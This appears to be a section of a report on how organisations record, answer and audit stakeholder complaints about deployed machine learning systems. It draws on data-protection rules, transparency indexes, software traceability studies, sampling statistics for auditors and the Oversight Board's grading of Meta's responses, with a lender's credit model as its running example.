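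European data protection law comes closest to requiring organisations to record and answer advice without obliging them to follow it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation planning high-risk processing of personal data must assess the impact and, where appropriate, seek the views of the people concerned. European regulators' guidelines from 2017 add that the organisation should document its reasons if its final decision differs from those views, or if it decides not to seek them. These documentation expectations appear only in the guidelines, so they carry less legal weight than the regulation itself.

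The clearest proposal was the US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a bill that did not become law. It would have required companies to document which stakeholder recommendations they had used to modify an automated decision system, along with "any recommendations not used and the rationale for such nonuse". A feedback record would contain almost exactly this information. Companies would also have had to send the Federal Trade Commission a summary report naming the stakeholders they had consulted.

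A company can avoid a duty of this kind by consulting nobody, since it then has no recommendations to explain. For some uses of AI, a November 2024 draft of California's privacy regulations would have required a business that had not consulted outsiders in its risk assessment to explain why, and to describe its safeguards against the risks of not consulting them.

Kaminski and Malgieri go further, suggesting that regulators could require companies to report when they deploy a system despite stakeholders' objections, and that a certain number of objections could trigger closer supervision or even a ban. They also discuss giving affected groups a veto but doubt there is the political will for it. Companies would object to the cost, and Kaminski and Malgieri acknowledge that different groups may want incompatible things. When they do, a duty to give reasons works better than a veto. If seasonal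 workers want twelve months of deposits to count and people who have just found a job want only the latest three, the lender can't satisfy both groups with one formula, but it can explain its choice to each.

These duties apply to advice that an organisation asked for, usually while assessing a system's risks. Even if the 2022 bill had passed, a company could have documented every workshop comment without keeping a comparable record of an unsolicited letter like the gardener's, which arrived after the model was in use.

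## What do organisations record in practice?

Nobody appears to have counted how often organisations that run machine learning systems record a link from feedback to a change. The available studies cover related questions, such as whom developers consult, how participatory projects describe their work, and what companies publish. The closest measurements come from software engineering, where researchers have counted links between bug reports and code changes. They found that many links are missing, although adding one takes only a few seconds.

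### Whom developers ask, and what happens next

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* compares official advice with commercial practice. It reviews 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, intergovernmental bodies and civil society groups, but excludes guidance written by private companies. Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involving stakeholders to give affected people more say in decisions. Only 11 per cent of the 130 practitioners surveyed gave this as a reason for involving stakeholders. The most common reason, chosen by 58 per cent, was to understand stakeholders' needs.

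Practitioners had involved typical end users in 58 per cent of cases. About 32 per cent of the practitioners said that their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11 per cent had involved any of those people. For the general public, 28 per cent said that their system affected them and 4 per cent had involved them.

About 42 practitioners knew that their system affected non-users, and about 14 had involved some. Even if all 14 were among the 42, two thirds of those who knew had not consulted any affected non-users. The researchers also tested whether practitioners involved a group more often when their system affected it, and found no significant difference. But with only 14 people in one category and about five in the other, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

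It is also uncertain how well the 130 represent the industry. The researchers recruited 99 of them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so they selected people with related skills, such as coding, and then asked about their experience with AI. They recruited the rest through their own online networks.

The survey measured involvement but not record keeping, so it does not show whether companies logged the comments they received. In the ten follow-up interviews, nearly half of the interviewees found it hard to get their findings acted on, and seven said that findings could conflict with what managers or colleagues already believed. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The same person had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but found that management was concerned only about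 bad press.

A feedback record should include the warning, the decision and the reason from that last episode. But the person most likely to write the entry has just been overruled, and the manager who made the decision may not want the real reason on file. The templates and logs described earlier all depend on somebody being willing to record the reason honestly. Ten volunteers can't show how common this problem is, but their experiences suggest that missing reasons are not always due to a lack of time or software.

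### Four projects built around participation

In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani examined four urban AI projects whose purpose is participation. He checked their public documents for the information that his proposed ledger would require. He coded an item as "reported" if the documents gave enough detail to copy into a ledger entry, "partial" if they mentioned it only in general terms, and "not specified" if it was absent or ambiguous.

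| Project | What participants contributed | How they were recruited | Their compensation | Links from contributions to changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIAI, Mid-Space and LIVS | Prompts and ratings for pictures of public spaces | Reported | Not specified | Partial |
| EVADIA+ | Views on planning, given in consultations | Partial | Not specified | Not specified |
| AI-EDI-Space and Street Review | Interviews and ratings of street photographs | Reported | Not specified | Partial |
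| WeDesign+ | Prompts for pictures of urban designs | Reported | Reported | Partial |

None of the four projects had documents that explicitly linked particular contributions to particular changes. The first project is an example of a "partial" record. Its documents report 3,350 prompts and more than 42,000 annotations, and explain that the developers used people's labels to train and evaluate a model. This shows that the labels as a whole had an effect, but a reader can't trace one participant's comment to a change in the prompts, the interface or the model. In WeDesign+, 29 workshop participants wrote 440 prompts and edited them as a group while they talked. Their reasons for an edit were easily lost unless somebody wrote them down immediately.

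Mushkani had a stake in the grades he assigned. He co-wrote papers about three of the projects, and the fourth, EVADIA+, comes from a research chair at his university. These ties could have made him generous, but he also had a reason to be strict, since gaps in existing documents strengthen the case for a ledger. He is the paper's only author, so he apparently assigned the grades alone. However, there are only four rows and the definitions are published, so anyone who doubts a grade can check it against the documents.

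The more serious limitation is that Mushkani examined only public documents. A project team could have an unpublished spreadsheet that connects every workshop comment to a change. The grades therefore show what an outsider can learn and probably understate what the teams know. But Mushkani chose projects with unusually rich participation, so an organisation with less, such as a lender that has never held a workshop, is unlikely to publish more.

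### A complaint that stops at the caseworker

In the scenario that de Troya and colleagues describe for the Dutch welfare tool, staff settle complaints one by one and nobody requests a change to the tool. The researchers developed this scenario using System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as a wrongful refusal of benefits, and then maps who gives instructions to whom and who reports back. Finally, the analyst looks for actions that would be unsafe to take or to omit, and describes how each could lead to a loss.

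Eight people took part in the study: four municipal employees, two members of an ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations. Six of them attended three-hour workshops, where they corrected and extended a draft map of the system. The researchers then carried out the full analysis themselves.

Two pieces of evidence support the scenario about complaints. In an interview, a participant said that the city passes each complaint to the relevant department and then to the caseworker responsible. The city's own assessment of the tool's effects on fundamental rights showed that nobody tracked the tool's error rate. According to the assessment, errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

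The researchers identified this hazard through analysis. They did not observe a complaint getting lost or a fault persisting as a result. They also did not interview the tool's developers, who might have described a route that the city's staff forgot to mention. The contractor does receive incident reports from the tool, but one participant could not tell whether these were caseworkers' accounts of citizens' cases or just technical error logs. If they are accounts of cases, some complaints may reach the developers.

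The city could settle the question in an afternoon by comparing a year's complaints with the change requests it sent to the contractor. The scenario is still worth taking seriously because the assessment's reasoning is circular, since errors can easily seem too rare to count when each caseworker sees only a few and nobody adds them up.

### Reports that developers say they could use

Developers sometimes fail to act on a complaint because they can't tell what it is about. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a website to help ordinary users report harmful output in a form that developers can use. They asked 45 university students to look for biases in Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from written prompts. The site could show the results of two prompts side by side. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until comparing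 them with those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality.

The students submitted 164 reports. The form asked what they had observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like if the problem were fixed. The answer to the last question is especially useful in a feedback record because it can become the expected behaviour when testing a change. Students could also tick a box to show that a report was relevant to their own identity, which gave developers some context without collecting detailed personal data.

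Ten practitioners who evaluate generative AI then read some of the reports. All found that the reports helped them understand the harms and decide how to respond. Several liked the explanations of who would be harmed, which simple ratings don't give them. But they expected long written answers to be hard to analyse in large numbers.

Some practitioners would prioritise reports that had surprised other users. One explained that such a problem might attract media attention if somebody posted it online. Deng and colleagues point out that this puts the company's reputation ahead of the people harmed. A company that sorts complaints this way should say so in its triage entries. Otherwise, a reader of the log might assume that the complaints at the top were the most serious.

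The study shows that professionals found the reports readable and interesting, but it doesn't show that the reports would lead to changes. The practitioners only imagined using them, and the reports concerned a model from outside their own work. Three of the ten had also taken part in the interviews that shaped the site's design, so they may have been inclined to view it favourably. Most of the ten worked for large American technology companies.

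Deng and colleagues also tested a filter by paying 84 people to check whether each report was clear and whether they could understand why its author found the pictures harmful. On average, about 80 per cent of the checkers could. But in a few cases the whole research team understood a report that most checkers did not, possibly because its author belonged to a minority with few members among the checkers. A company that logged only the reports that passed a majority vote would have no record of some of these complaints. It should log each report first and then record the vote as part of the triage.

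### What the largest developers publish

The developers of the best-known models publish plenty about the changes they make but much less about the feedback they receive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. Each company could earn one point for disclosing each of 100 kinds of information. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time before discussing their differences.

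All 13 companies earned the point for publishing a change log. At least six, including Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI, had no published protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which can make it hard to tell which model a change applies to.

To earn the point for feedback, a company has to disclose how users can submit it and summarise the main categories it receives. This is one of seven points for monitoring after release, which also cover security incidents and rewards for finding faults, among other things. IBM earned all seven, so it met the feedback requirement. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none, though they may well have feedback buttons, since a button without a published summary is not enough. The other eight companies scored between 29 and 86 per cent for the group, but these scores do not show which of them earned the feedback point.

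None of the 100 items covers whether a company links its changes to feedback. A developer could therefore earn both points with a feedback summary in which users complain about long-winded answers and a change log that mentions shorter ones. A reader would naturally connect the two, but would be guessing from the order of events. The index could add an item on whether at least some change log entries cite the feedback behind them. This would be little extra work for the researchers, and it might encourage companies to add the references.

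The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The fall is probably due in part to the new questions, since only nine of the 100 stayed the same and many of the new ones are stricter. But companies have also become less willing to take part. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before. The researchers compiled the information themselves for six of the 13 companies scored, including Anthropic and Mistral. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined and received no score.

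### How often software teams leave out the link

Programmers have linked problems to changes for decades. When they save a change to the code, known as a commit, they write a short message with it. If the change fixes a reported bug, they can include the report's number in the message, and the software turns the number into a link.

Organisations often don't record which request led to a change. In *Traceability in the Wild*, Rath, Rendall and colleagues (2018) examined six open-source projects and found that on average only 60 per cent of commits were linked to a bug report or other request. Some of the other commits may not have come from a request, for example when a programmer was tidying up code. To find out what was missing, Bachmann, Bird and colleagues (2010), in *The Missing Links*, asked an experienced developer of the Apache web server to go through all 493 commits from a six-week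 period. Many of the bug fixes had no entry in the bug tracker, so even a perfect search of the tracker would not have found a report to link them to.

Missing links distort analysis most when they are not missing at random. *Fair and Balanced?* (Bird, Bachmann and colleagues, 2009) compared linked and unlinked fixes in several projects and found systematic differences. In some projects, fixes for severe bugs were less likely to be linked than fixes for minor ones. A study of only the linked fixes would have misrepresented what the programmers worked on, and a bug-prediction model trained on them would have learned too much from minor bugs.

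The same thing could happen at the lender. Suppose it receives 20 serious complaints about its model and 80 minor ones, and acts on half of each. Staff fix the serious problems in a hurry and link only three of the ten changes to a complaint. They have more time for the minor ones and link 36 of the 40. The log would then show that the lender acted on 15 per cent of serious complaints and 45 per cent of minor ones, when the true figure for both was 50 per cent. A log that linked few changes, but the same share of each kind, would be less misleading because it would understate both figures to the same degree.

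### Can software find the missing links?

Since at least the early 2010s, researchers have tried to recover missing links between reports and commits automatically, usually by comparing their wording, dates and authors. Rath and colleagues trained and tested a program that does this. When it suggested links for a programmer to choose from, it found 96 per cent of the correct ones, but the programmer would have to reject about two wrong suggestions for each correct one. When the program added links by itself and had to make fewer errors, at least 89 per cent of the links it added were correct in every project, but it found only half of the missing ones.

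Language models have improved on this, though some of the earlier reported progress came from easy tests. Huang, Widyasari and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Back to the Basics* that earlier tests gave programs too few wrong answers to choose from. A real project has thousands of commits, and many resemble the right one. On a more realistic test with 20 open-source projects, the best earlier deep-learning method performed less than half as well as before, and a decades-old word-matching method did better. The researchers then searched all the commits and used a language model to reorder the results. This method put a correct commit first about three times in four.

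That would greatly help a programmer looking for a particular fix. It is less suited to deciding whether a complaint led to a change, because tests of this kind normally use reports known to have a fix. A complaint that everyone ignored has no correct match, but a program that always ranks the commits will still put one first.

Machine learning updates are probably harder to match to feedback than ordinary bug fixes. The gardener wrote about her winter earnings and her van, while the matching entry in the lender's files might read "retrain on dataset 31", which has no words in common with what she wrote. A language model could connect the two if the dataset's documentation mentioned twelve months of deposits, but it would have little evidence if the documentation listed only file names and dates.

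App store reviews are a closer parallel to public complaints, since most reviewers are not programmers and don't know how the app works. In *User Reviews Matter!*, Palomba, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2015) matched reviews of 100 Android apps to later changes in the apps' code. They found a matching change for about half of the reviews that contained a usable request or bug report. Ratings also tended to rise more for apps whose developers had addressed more of the reviews.

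These results are encouraging, but they depend on matching texts. A developer may have planned a dark mode for months before a reviewer asked for one, and the method would still count the review as addressed. Better ratings could also have another cause, since a team with time to answer reviewers probably has time to improve the app in other ways.

For the lender, recovered links are most useful as reminders. A program could compare each new model version with recent complaints and prompt the modelling team to say whether any likely match influenced it. The team would answer within days, while they still remembered. The log should distinguish links that staff entered unprompted, links they confirmed after a suggestion, and links that only the program proposed. Links in the last group show only that a complaint and a change are similar, and the person who made the change may never have seen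 the complaint.

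## What can an auditor conclude from the record?

An auditor can use a log of complaints, decisions and changes to estimate how responsive the lender is. The auditor needs random samples, because checking every entry would take too long and checking only the cases the lender suggests would give a flattering picture. The auditor should trace one sample of complaints to their outcomes and one sample of changes back to the reasons for them.

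Financial auditors also work in both directions. They trace delivery notes to the accounts to check whether the company left out any sales, and trace entries in the accounts back to delivery notes to check whether it invented any.

### Forward from complaints, backward from changes

For the forward sample, suppose the auditor picks 60 of the 900 complaints that the lender received last year and checks whether each led to a change or a reasoned refusal. The auditor should pick them from the places where complaints arrive, such as the inbox and the call recordings, because a neglected complaint may never have reached the log. It also helps to collect the files on the day the sample is drawn, before anyone can tidy them, and to leave out the last few weeks' complaints, which the lender may reasonably still be considering. A ticket marked "closed" doesn't count as an outcome unless the file contains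 the change or the reason for refusing one.

An auditor can use this sample to find letters that nobody read and complaints that went to the modelling team and never got an answer, but not changes that had nothing to do with a complaint.

For the backward sample, the auditor lists the changes that went live and asks for the reason for each. The list should come from the live system, including the model files that produced scores and the dated instructions to loan officers. A list from the feedback log would contain only the changes that somebody chose to enter. If the lender made 24 changes in the year, the auditor can check them all:

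| What the auditor found | Changes |
|---|---|
| A reason entered before the change went live, citing feedback | 10 |
| A reason entered before the change went live, citing something else, such as fraud | 7 |
| A reason entered only afterwards | 3 |
| No reason | 4 |

The seven changes with other reasons are not a fault, since a lender doesn't need a complaint to respond to fraud. The three late reasons need a closer look. In an emergency, staff may fix the system first and write the entry the next morning. But a reason entered eight months later, in the week before the audit, may be a guess or an invention. An auditor can sometimes tell from the content, for example if the reason cites a default rate that the lender had not yet calculated when it made the decision. Ojewale and colleagues want every redeployment to be traceable to a reason, an updated evaluation and an explicit approval.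 If someone made up the reason later, the other two will often be missing.

The two samples can also contradict each other. The lender may have told a complainant that her letter led to version 9, while the entry for version 9 cites only a rise in fraud. The auditor should then ask the modelling team whether they saw the letter.

### Measures of responsiveness

The auditor can summarise the samples in four measures, each of which is easy to inflate:

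| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints with an outcome | Complaints that led to a change or a reasoned refusal, divided by all complaints in the sample | The lender counts closed tickets |
| Changes with a reason | Changes with a reason entered before they went live, divided by all changes | The lender lists only the changes in its log |
| Time to decision | Days from receipt to decision | The lender leaves out complaints that are still open |
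| Fixes that worked | Fixes that passed a test of change, divided by all fixes | The lender divides by only the fixes it tested |

The gardener waited 31 days for a decision and 77 for the new version, and the auditor should report both kinds of delay. The average time to a decision can mislead because it leaves out complaints that are still open. If the lender decides the easy half of its complaints within 20 days and leaves the rest open for a year, the average during that year will be 20 days or less. A safer measure is the share of complaints that the lender decided within, say, 60 days, counting every complaint that is at least 60 days old.

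The last measure depends heavily on the denominator. If the lender made 20 fixes, tested 12 and found that 9 passed, it could report a success rate of 75 per cent. But only 45 per cent of all its fixes have passed a test. The true success rate could be anywhere from 45 to 85 per cent, depending on how many of the eight untested fixes work.

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* also proposes measuring audit success, which is whether an independent reviewer can reconstruct the path from a contribution to a change, and verify the test, within a fixed time. The time limit is a good idea because an ombudsman with forty cases has little use for links that take a specialist a week to find.

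Suppose all 60 complaints in the forward sample have an outcome. The auditor still can't conclude that the lender answered everyone. If 5 per cent of all complaints lacked an outcome, the chance of finding none in a sample of 60 would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or just under 5 per cent. The auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true share is below about 5 per cent, but no more than that. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the size of the sample. To bring the limit down to 1 per cent, the auditor would need a clean sample of about 300. If even one of the 60 complaints lacked an outcome, the limit would rise to nearly 8 per cent.

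With 900 complaints a year, the lender could have neglected 40 people and still had about a 6 per cent chance of passing with a perfect score. The calculation covers only the complaints available to sample. If staff deleted some from the inbox, no sample of the rest can reveal it.

### Comparing groups of complainants

The auditor should also break down each measure by stakeholder group, because a good overall figure can hide the neglect of a small group. A random sample of 60 may include only one or two complaints from such a group, so the auditor should draw a separate sample from each group that matters.

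Suppose the lender also sells its scores to car dealers, who use them to offer finance. The auditor samples 40 complaints from refused applicants and finds that 12 led to changes, or 30 per cent. Of 90 complaints from the dealers, 45 did, or 50 per cent. The standard error of the 20-point gap is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 40 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 90) ≈ 0.09

or 9 points, so the true gap is probably between 2 and 38 points. If the lender were equally likely to act on both groups' complaints, a gap this large would appear by chance only about three times in 100. The evidence is much weaker if 30 of the dealers' 45 successful complaints were about the same fault and one update fixed it. An auditor who makes ten such comparisons, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, also has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one.

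Even a gap too large to blame on chance does not prove that the lender neglects applicants, because the dealers may have had better grounds for complaint. To check, the auditor can remove the names and letterheads and ask independent reviewers which complaints identified a real fault. The table shows two possible results, assuming that the lender made changes only in response to justified complaints:

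| | Refused applicants | Car dealers |
|---|---|---|
| Led to a change | 12 of 40 (30%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |
| If reviewers find 16 and 60 justified | 12 of 16 (75%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| If reviewers find 30 and 60 justified | 12 of 30 (40%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |

In the first case, the lender treated justified complaints from both groups alike. In the second case, it acted on justified complaints far more often when they came from paying customers, and it should have to explain why.

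The reviewers' judgments can be biased too. A car dealer can attach a spreadsheet of 200 similar customers, while the gardener knows only her own case and may describe it badly. If the reviewers see only the letters, they will tend to find the dealer's complaint better founded. They should therefore see the application data and the model's scores as well.

### Why a high rate of changes is a bad target

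It would be tempting to rank lenders by the share of complaints that lead to a change. Imagine two lenders that each receive 100 complaints, of which 30 are justified:

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Justified complaints acted on | 28 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Unjustified complaints acted on | 0 of 70 | 45 of 70 |
| Complaints that led to a change | 28% | 60% |
| Correct decisions | 98% | 40% |

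Lender B has more than twice Lender A's rate of changes, although it ignored half of the people with a real grievance and made 45 changes it should not have made, some of which may have harmed other borrowers. If a regulator rewarded lenders for a high rate, Lender A would have good reason to copy Lender B. Lender A could also raise its rate by inviting requests that are easy to grant, such as larger type on the application form, and by making it harder to complain about the scores.

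An auditor should instead check whether the decisions were sound by having reviewers assess a sample that includes refusals. This takes more work, and the resulting number is less tidy because reviewers will sometimes disagree, but a lender can't improve it just by saying yes more often.

### How the Oversight Board grades Meta's answers

For years, the Oversight Board has publicly tracked Meta's responses to the Board's recommendations. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Board in 2020 to review its decisions about what people may post. Meta must obey the Board's rulings on individual posts. It can decline the recommendations but must answer them publicly within 60 days. Many recommendations concern Meta's written rules, and others concern the automated systems and human reviewers that enforce them.

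*Burden of Proof* (Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tracking developed. In its first year, the Oversight Board noted only whether Meta had agreed to a recommendation, and had no independent way to check what Meta then did. In July 2021 it set up a committee to check this and hired staff to support it. The Board now assesses both Meta's answer and its later actions. According to the Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*, an answer is comprehensive if it addresses every part of the recommendation, gives a concrete timeline and commits to action. The Board gives Meta's actions one of several grades, depending on the proof.

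The most recent full breakdown appears to be in the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), which covers 317 recommendations up to 18 August 2025:

| Grade | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published proof of full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published proof of partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, but has published no proof | 47 | 15% |
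| Declined after a feasibility assessment | 12 | 4% |
| Declined | 34 | 11% |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% |

The rows add up to 315, so two recommendations are missing, perhaps because Meta had not yet answered them. The Board reports that 74 per cent are implemented, in progress or work that Meta says it already does. The first four rows come to 77 per cent, and the Board doesn't explain the difference. Only 34 per cent have proof of full or partial implementation.

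Meta reports a higher figure. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that, as of 31 December 2025, the company had committed to implementing 80 per cent of 326 recommendations, or to exploring whether it could. The lists and dates differ slightly, but the gap between 80 and 34 per cent comes mostly from what each side counts. Meta's figure includes recommendations it has only promised to explore. In its appendix for the second half of 2025, Meta listed 43 policy recommendations, of which 6 were complete and 34 still in progress. An auditor should similarly separate changes the lender has proved from those it has only promised.

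The grades also distinguish between declining a recommendation with an explanation, which counts as a response, and leaving it out or answering a different one, which does not. A simple yes or no would merge these cases. In 2021, for example, the Board asked for a report on how Meta had enforced all its rules during the pandemic, but Meta replied about its efforts against COVID-19 misinformation. Shiffman and colleagues report that after such misunderstandings, the Board began to ask for only one change per recommendation and to specify in advance what would count as implementing it. The lender could do the same when it promises a complainant a change.

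Proof has become more common. In December 2023, 41 per cent of closed recommendations had proof of full or partial implementation, and for 29 per cent the Board had only Meta's word. The August 2025 figures work out at 47 and 21 per cent. But half of the recommendations proven in 2023 concerned the wording of Meta's rules, which is much easier to prove because anyone can read it. Nearly half of those in progress concerned enforcement, where changes take longer and proof usually requires internal data. The lender would likewise find it easier to prove that it had reworded a refusal letter than that it had retrained a model, so an auditor should report the two kinds of change separately.

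Even when Meta has clearly made a change, the Board may not know what it achieved. After the Board criticised how Meta handled an altered video of President Biden, the company began labelling AI-generated and altered content in May 2024. Over 29 days that October, people saw more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. They clicked for details on about 2 per cent of the items on Facebook and 4 per cent on Instagram. These figures show that Meta applied the labels, but not whether fewer people were deceived as a result.

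The evidence is better where the recommendation concerned something measurable. The Board had complained that Meta was slow to deal with reports from its "trusted partners", organisations that alert it to emerging dangers. According to Meta's own figures, which the Board depended on, the company resolved 69 per cent of the partners' cases within five days in the second quarter of 2022 and 81 per cent two years later, while receiving four times as much material.

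In another case, the Board did its own count of posts. It had persuaded Meta to relax its near-total ban on using the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", for people Meta considers dangerous. The average number of widely viewed posts per day containing the word was 19.5 per cent higher after the change than before. The increase fits the purpose of the change, but the Board compared two different periods, and use of the word probably also depends on the news.

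The tracking only follows recommendations through to what Meta did about them. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025) recounts that Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States in January 2025. In April, the Board said Meta had acted hastily and recommended that it study the effects of the programme's replacement. The tracker can cover Meta's response to that recommendation, but not whether anyone outside Meta had asked for the change. An auditor who started from Meta's biggest policy changes of the year would have found this one quickly.

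### Records that leave things out or exist for show

The main objection to auditing a company through its own record is that the company writes it. The lender can omit awkward complaints, credit stakeholders with changes it had already planned, or fill in every field with meaningless phrases. An auditor has ways to detect each of these, but none is reliable alone.

An auditor can use outside registers to estimate how many complaints are missing from a log. Suppose the ombudsman has 50 complaints from people who say they wrote to the lender first, and the auditor finds 44 of them in the lender's log. That suggests the log contains about 88 per cent of complaints, with a margin of roughly 9 points either way. The estimate is probably too high, because people who go on to an ombudsman tend to be persistent, and the lender is more likely to have logged someone who wrote three times than someone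 who gave up after one letter. However, some of the missing six may never have written to the lender, which would bias the estimate in the other direction.

The auditor can also send test complaints and see whether they reach the log. Pairs of similar complaints are especially informative because the auditor doesn't have to judge whether one had more merit than the other. The auditor might write 30 pairs of letters about similar refusals, with one letter in each pair from an applicant and the other from a car dealer. Suppose the lender treats 18 pairs alike, refers only the dealer's letter to the modelling team in 10, and refers only the applicant's in 2. If the lender had no preference, the chance of at least 10 of the 12 unequal pairs favouring the dealer would be about 1 in 50. A regulator or the lender's directors would have to agree to the test beforehand. The auditor should withdraw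 the letters before anyone changes a model because of them, so the test can show how the lender receives and sorts complaints but not whether it fixes faults.

A change that was already planned before the complaint is harder to detect, because the complaint and the change both exist and may concern the same fault. The auditor should look for evidence of the change that predates the complaint, such as budgets, meeting notes or the date when somebody first wrote the code. If an analyst proposed the twelve-month income figure in October, the gardener's letter of February can't have given the lender the idea. The letter may still have persuaded the lender to make the change in May instead of the following year, in which case the record should credit it only with the earlier date. Time stamps are of limited help because staff can enter a false reason on the correct date.

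To identify entries written only for show, an auditor has to read them and talk to people. Mushkani expects that some organisations will focus on filling in his ledger without giving participants any more power, and calls for independent reviewers to judge the quality of participation as well as the completeness of the entries. The auditor can ask a complainant whether the entry describes what she meant, and ask the person who signed a decision to explain it without notes. Both may misremember, and people whose complaints failed may be unhappy with even a fair entry. But if the same polite formula appears under 40 refusals and nobody can explain what it meant in any of them, that is evidence that the entries were written for show, which the completion rate would not reveal.

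Filling in forms has some value even when the motive is poor. De Troya and colleagues cite research finding that public registers of government algorithms can have a "disciplinary effect", because officials have to take stock of their systems and the risks to complete the entries. Likewise, the lender's staff might notice that they have no reason for a refusal when they try to fill it in.

Mushkani also suggests discouraging some omissions by letting a community organisation use a voucher to block the release of any change that has no linked test and test result. This gives maintainers a reason to enter links, but not to make sure they are accurate. He concedes that the ledger can't ensure that everything relevant is recorded. It only makes gaps easier to find for people with the incentive and means to look.

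### What auditors need to see

How far an auditor can get depends on access. Verma and colleagues define auditability partly by whether the data, decisions and processes are available and traceable, and observe that developers often regard documentation as optional because they are busy with several projects at once. The table sets out what each further kind of access would add in the lender's case:

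| Access to | What the auditor can find out | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | What the lender says it did | Whether it did it |
| The log, without names | Whether logged complaints have outcomes, and how long these took | Whether the log is complete and fair |
| The inbox, the original letters and the complainants | Whether complaints are missing or misdescribed | Whether the stated reasons were the real ones |
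| Planning documents and staff | Whether the lender had already planned a change | Whether it would have made the change anyway |
| Old and new versions of the model, with test data | Whether the change solved the problem | Why the lender made it |

The study of the Dutch welfare tool shows how much the first row leaves out. The city's public register describes the tool's data, legal basis and complaints procedure. De Troya and colleagues, with help from city staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups, identified hazards they could not have seen from the register alone, including people being unable to contest a wrong decision. The city must cooperate with an ombudsman's investigation, but a civil society group can only publish what it finds.

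Complete access isn't realistic either. The welfare tool's decisions depend on sensitive personal data, so the source code alone doesn't explain them. De Troya and colleagues add that publishing every document in advance would heavily burden the city. Some critics of the registers therefore want them to serve watchdogs and oversight bodies, which can use detailed information, more than the general public.

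Auditors may also not know what to ask for. Shiffman and colleagues found that knowing what to request was harder than obtaining the data. Meta was often hesitant to share data for privacy or security reasons, but sometimes it did not track what the Board wanted or could not measure it accurately enough. Shiffman and colleagues advise regulators to first find out what data a company already has. At the lender, an auditor who asks for "all complaints about fairness" may get nothing, because staff file complaints by product. If the auditor instead asks for every complaint about a refused van loan, with the score and the model version, staff might be able to answer in an afternoon.

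Ojewale and colleagues ask who controls access to the logs and how long the organisation keeps them. If the lender can decide each year what the auditor sees, it can withhold the worst files without deleting anything. A regulator or a contract should set the terms before the first audit, including the auditor's right to choose the sample and contact complainants. Verma and colleagues warn that an external audit can also come too late for the people affected, since harm may spread while a deployed system awaits review. An auditor who finds a neglected complaint should therefore tell the lender promptly, without waiting for the report to appear.

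The auditor also needs a rule for files it doesn't receive. The Oversight Board leaves the burden of proof with Meta and doesn't credit it with full implementation until it has published evidence. The auditor could apply the same rule to the lender. If the lender withholds the files on 6 of the 60 sampled complaints and the other 54 all have outcomes, the auditor should report that 54 of 60 have a proven outcome, not 54 of 54.
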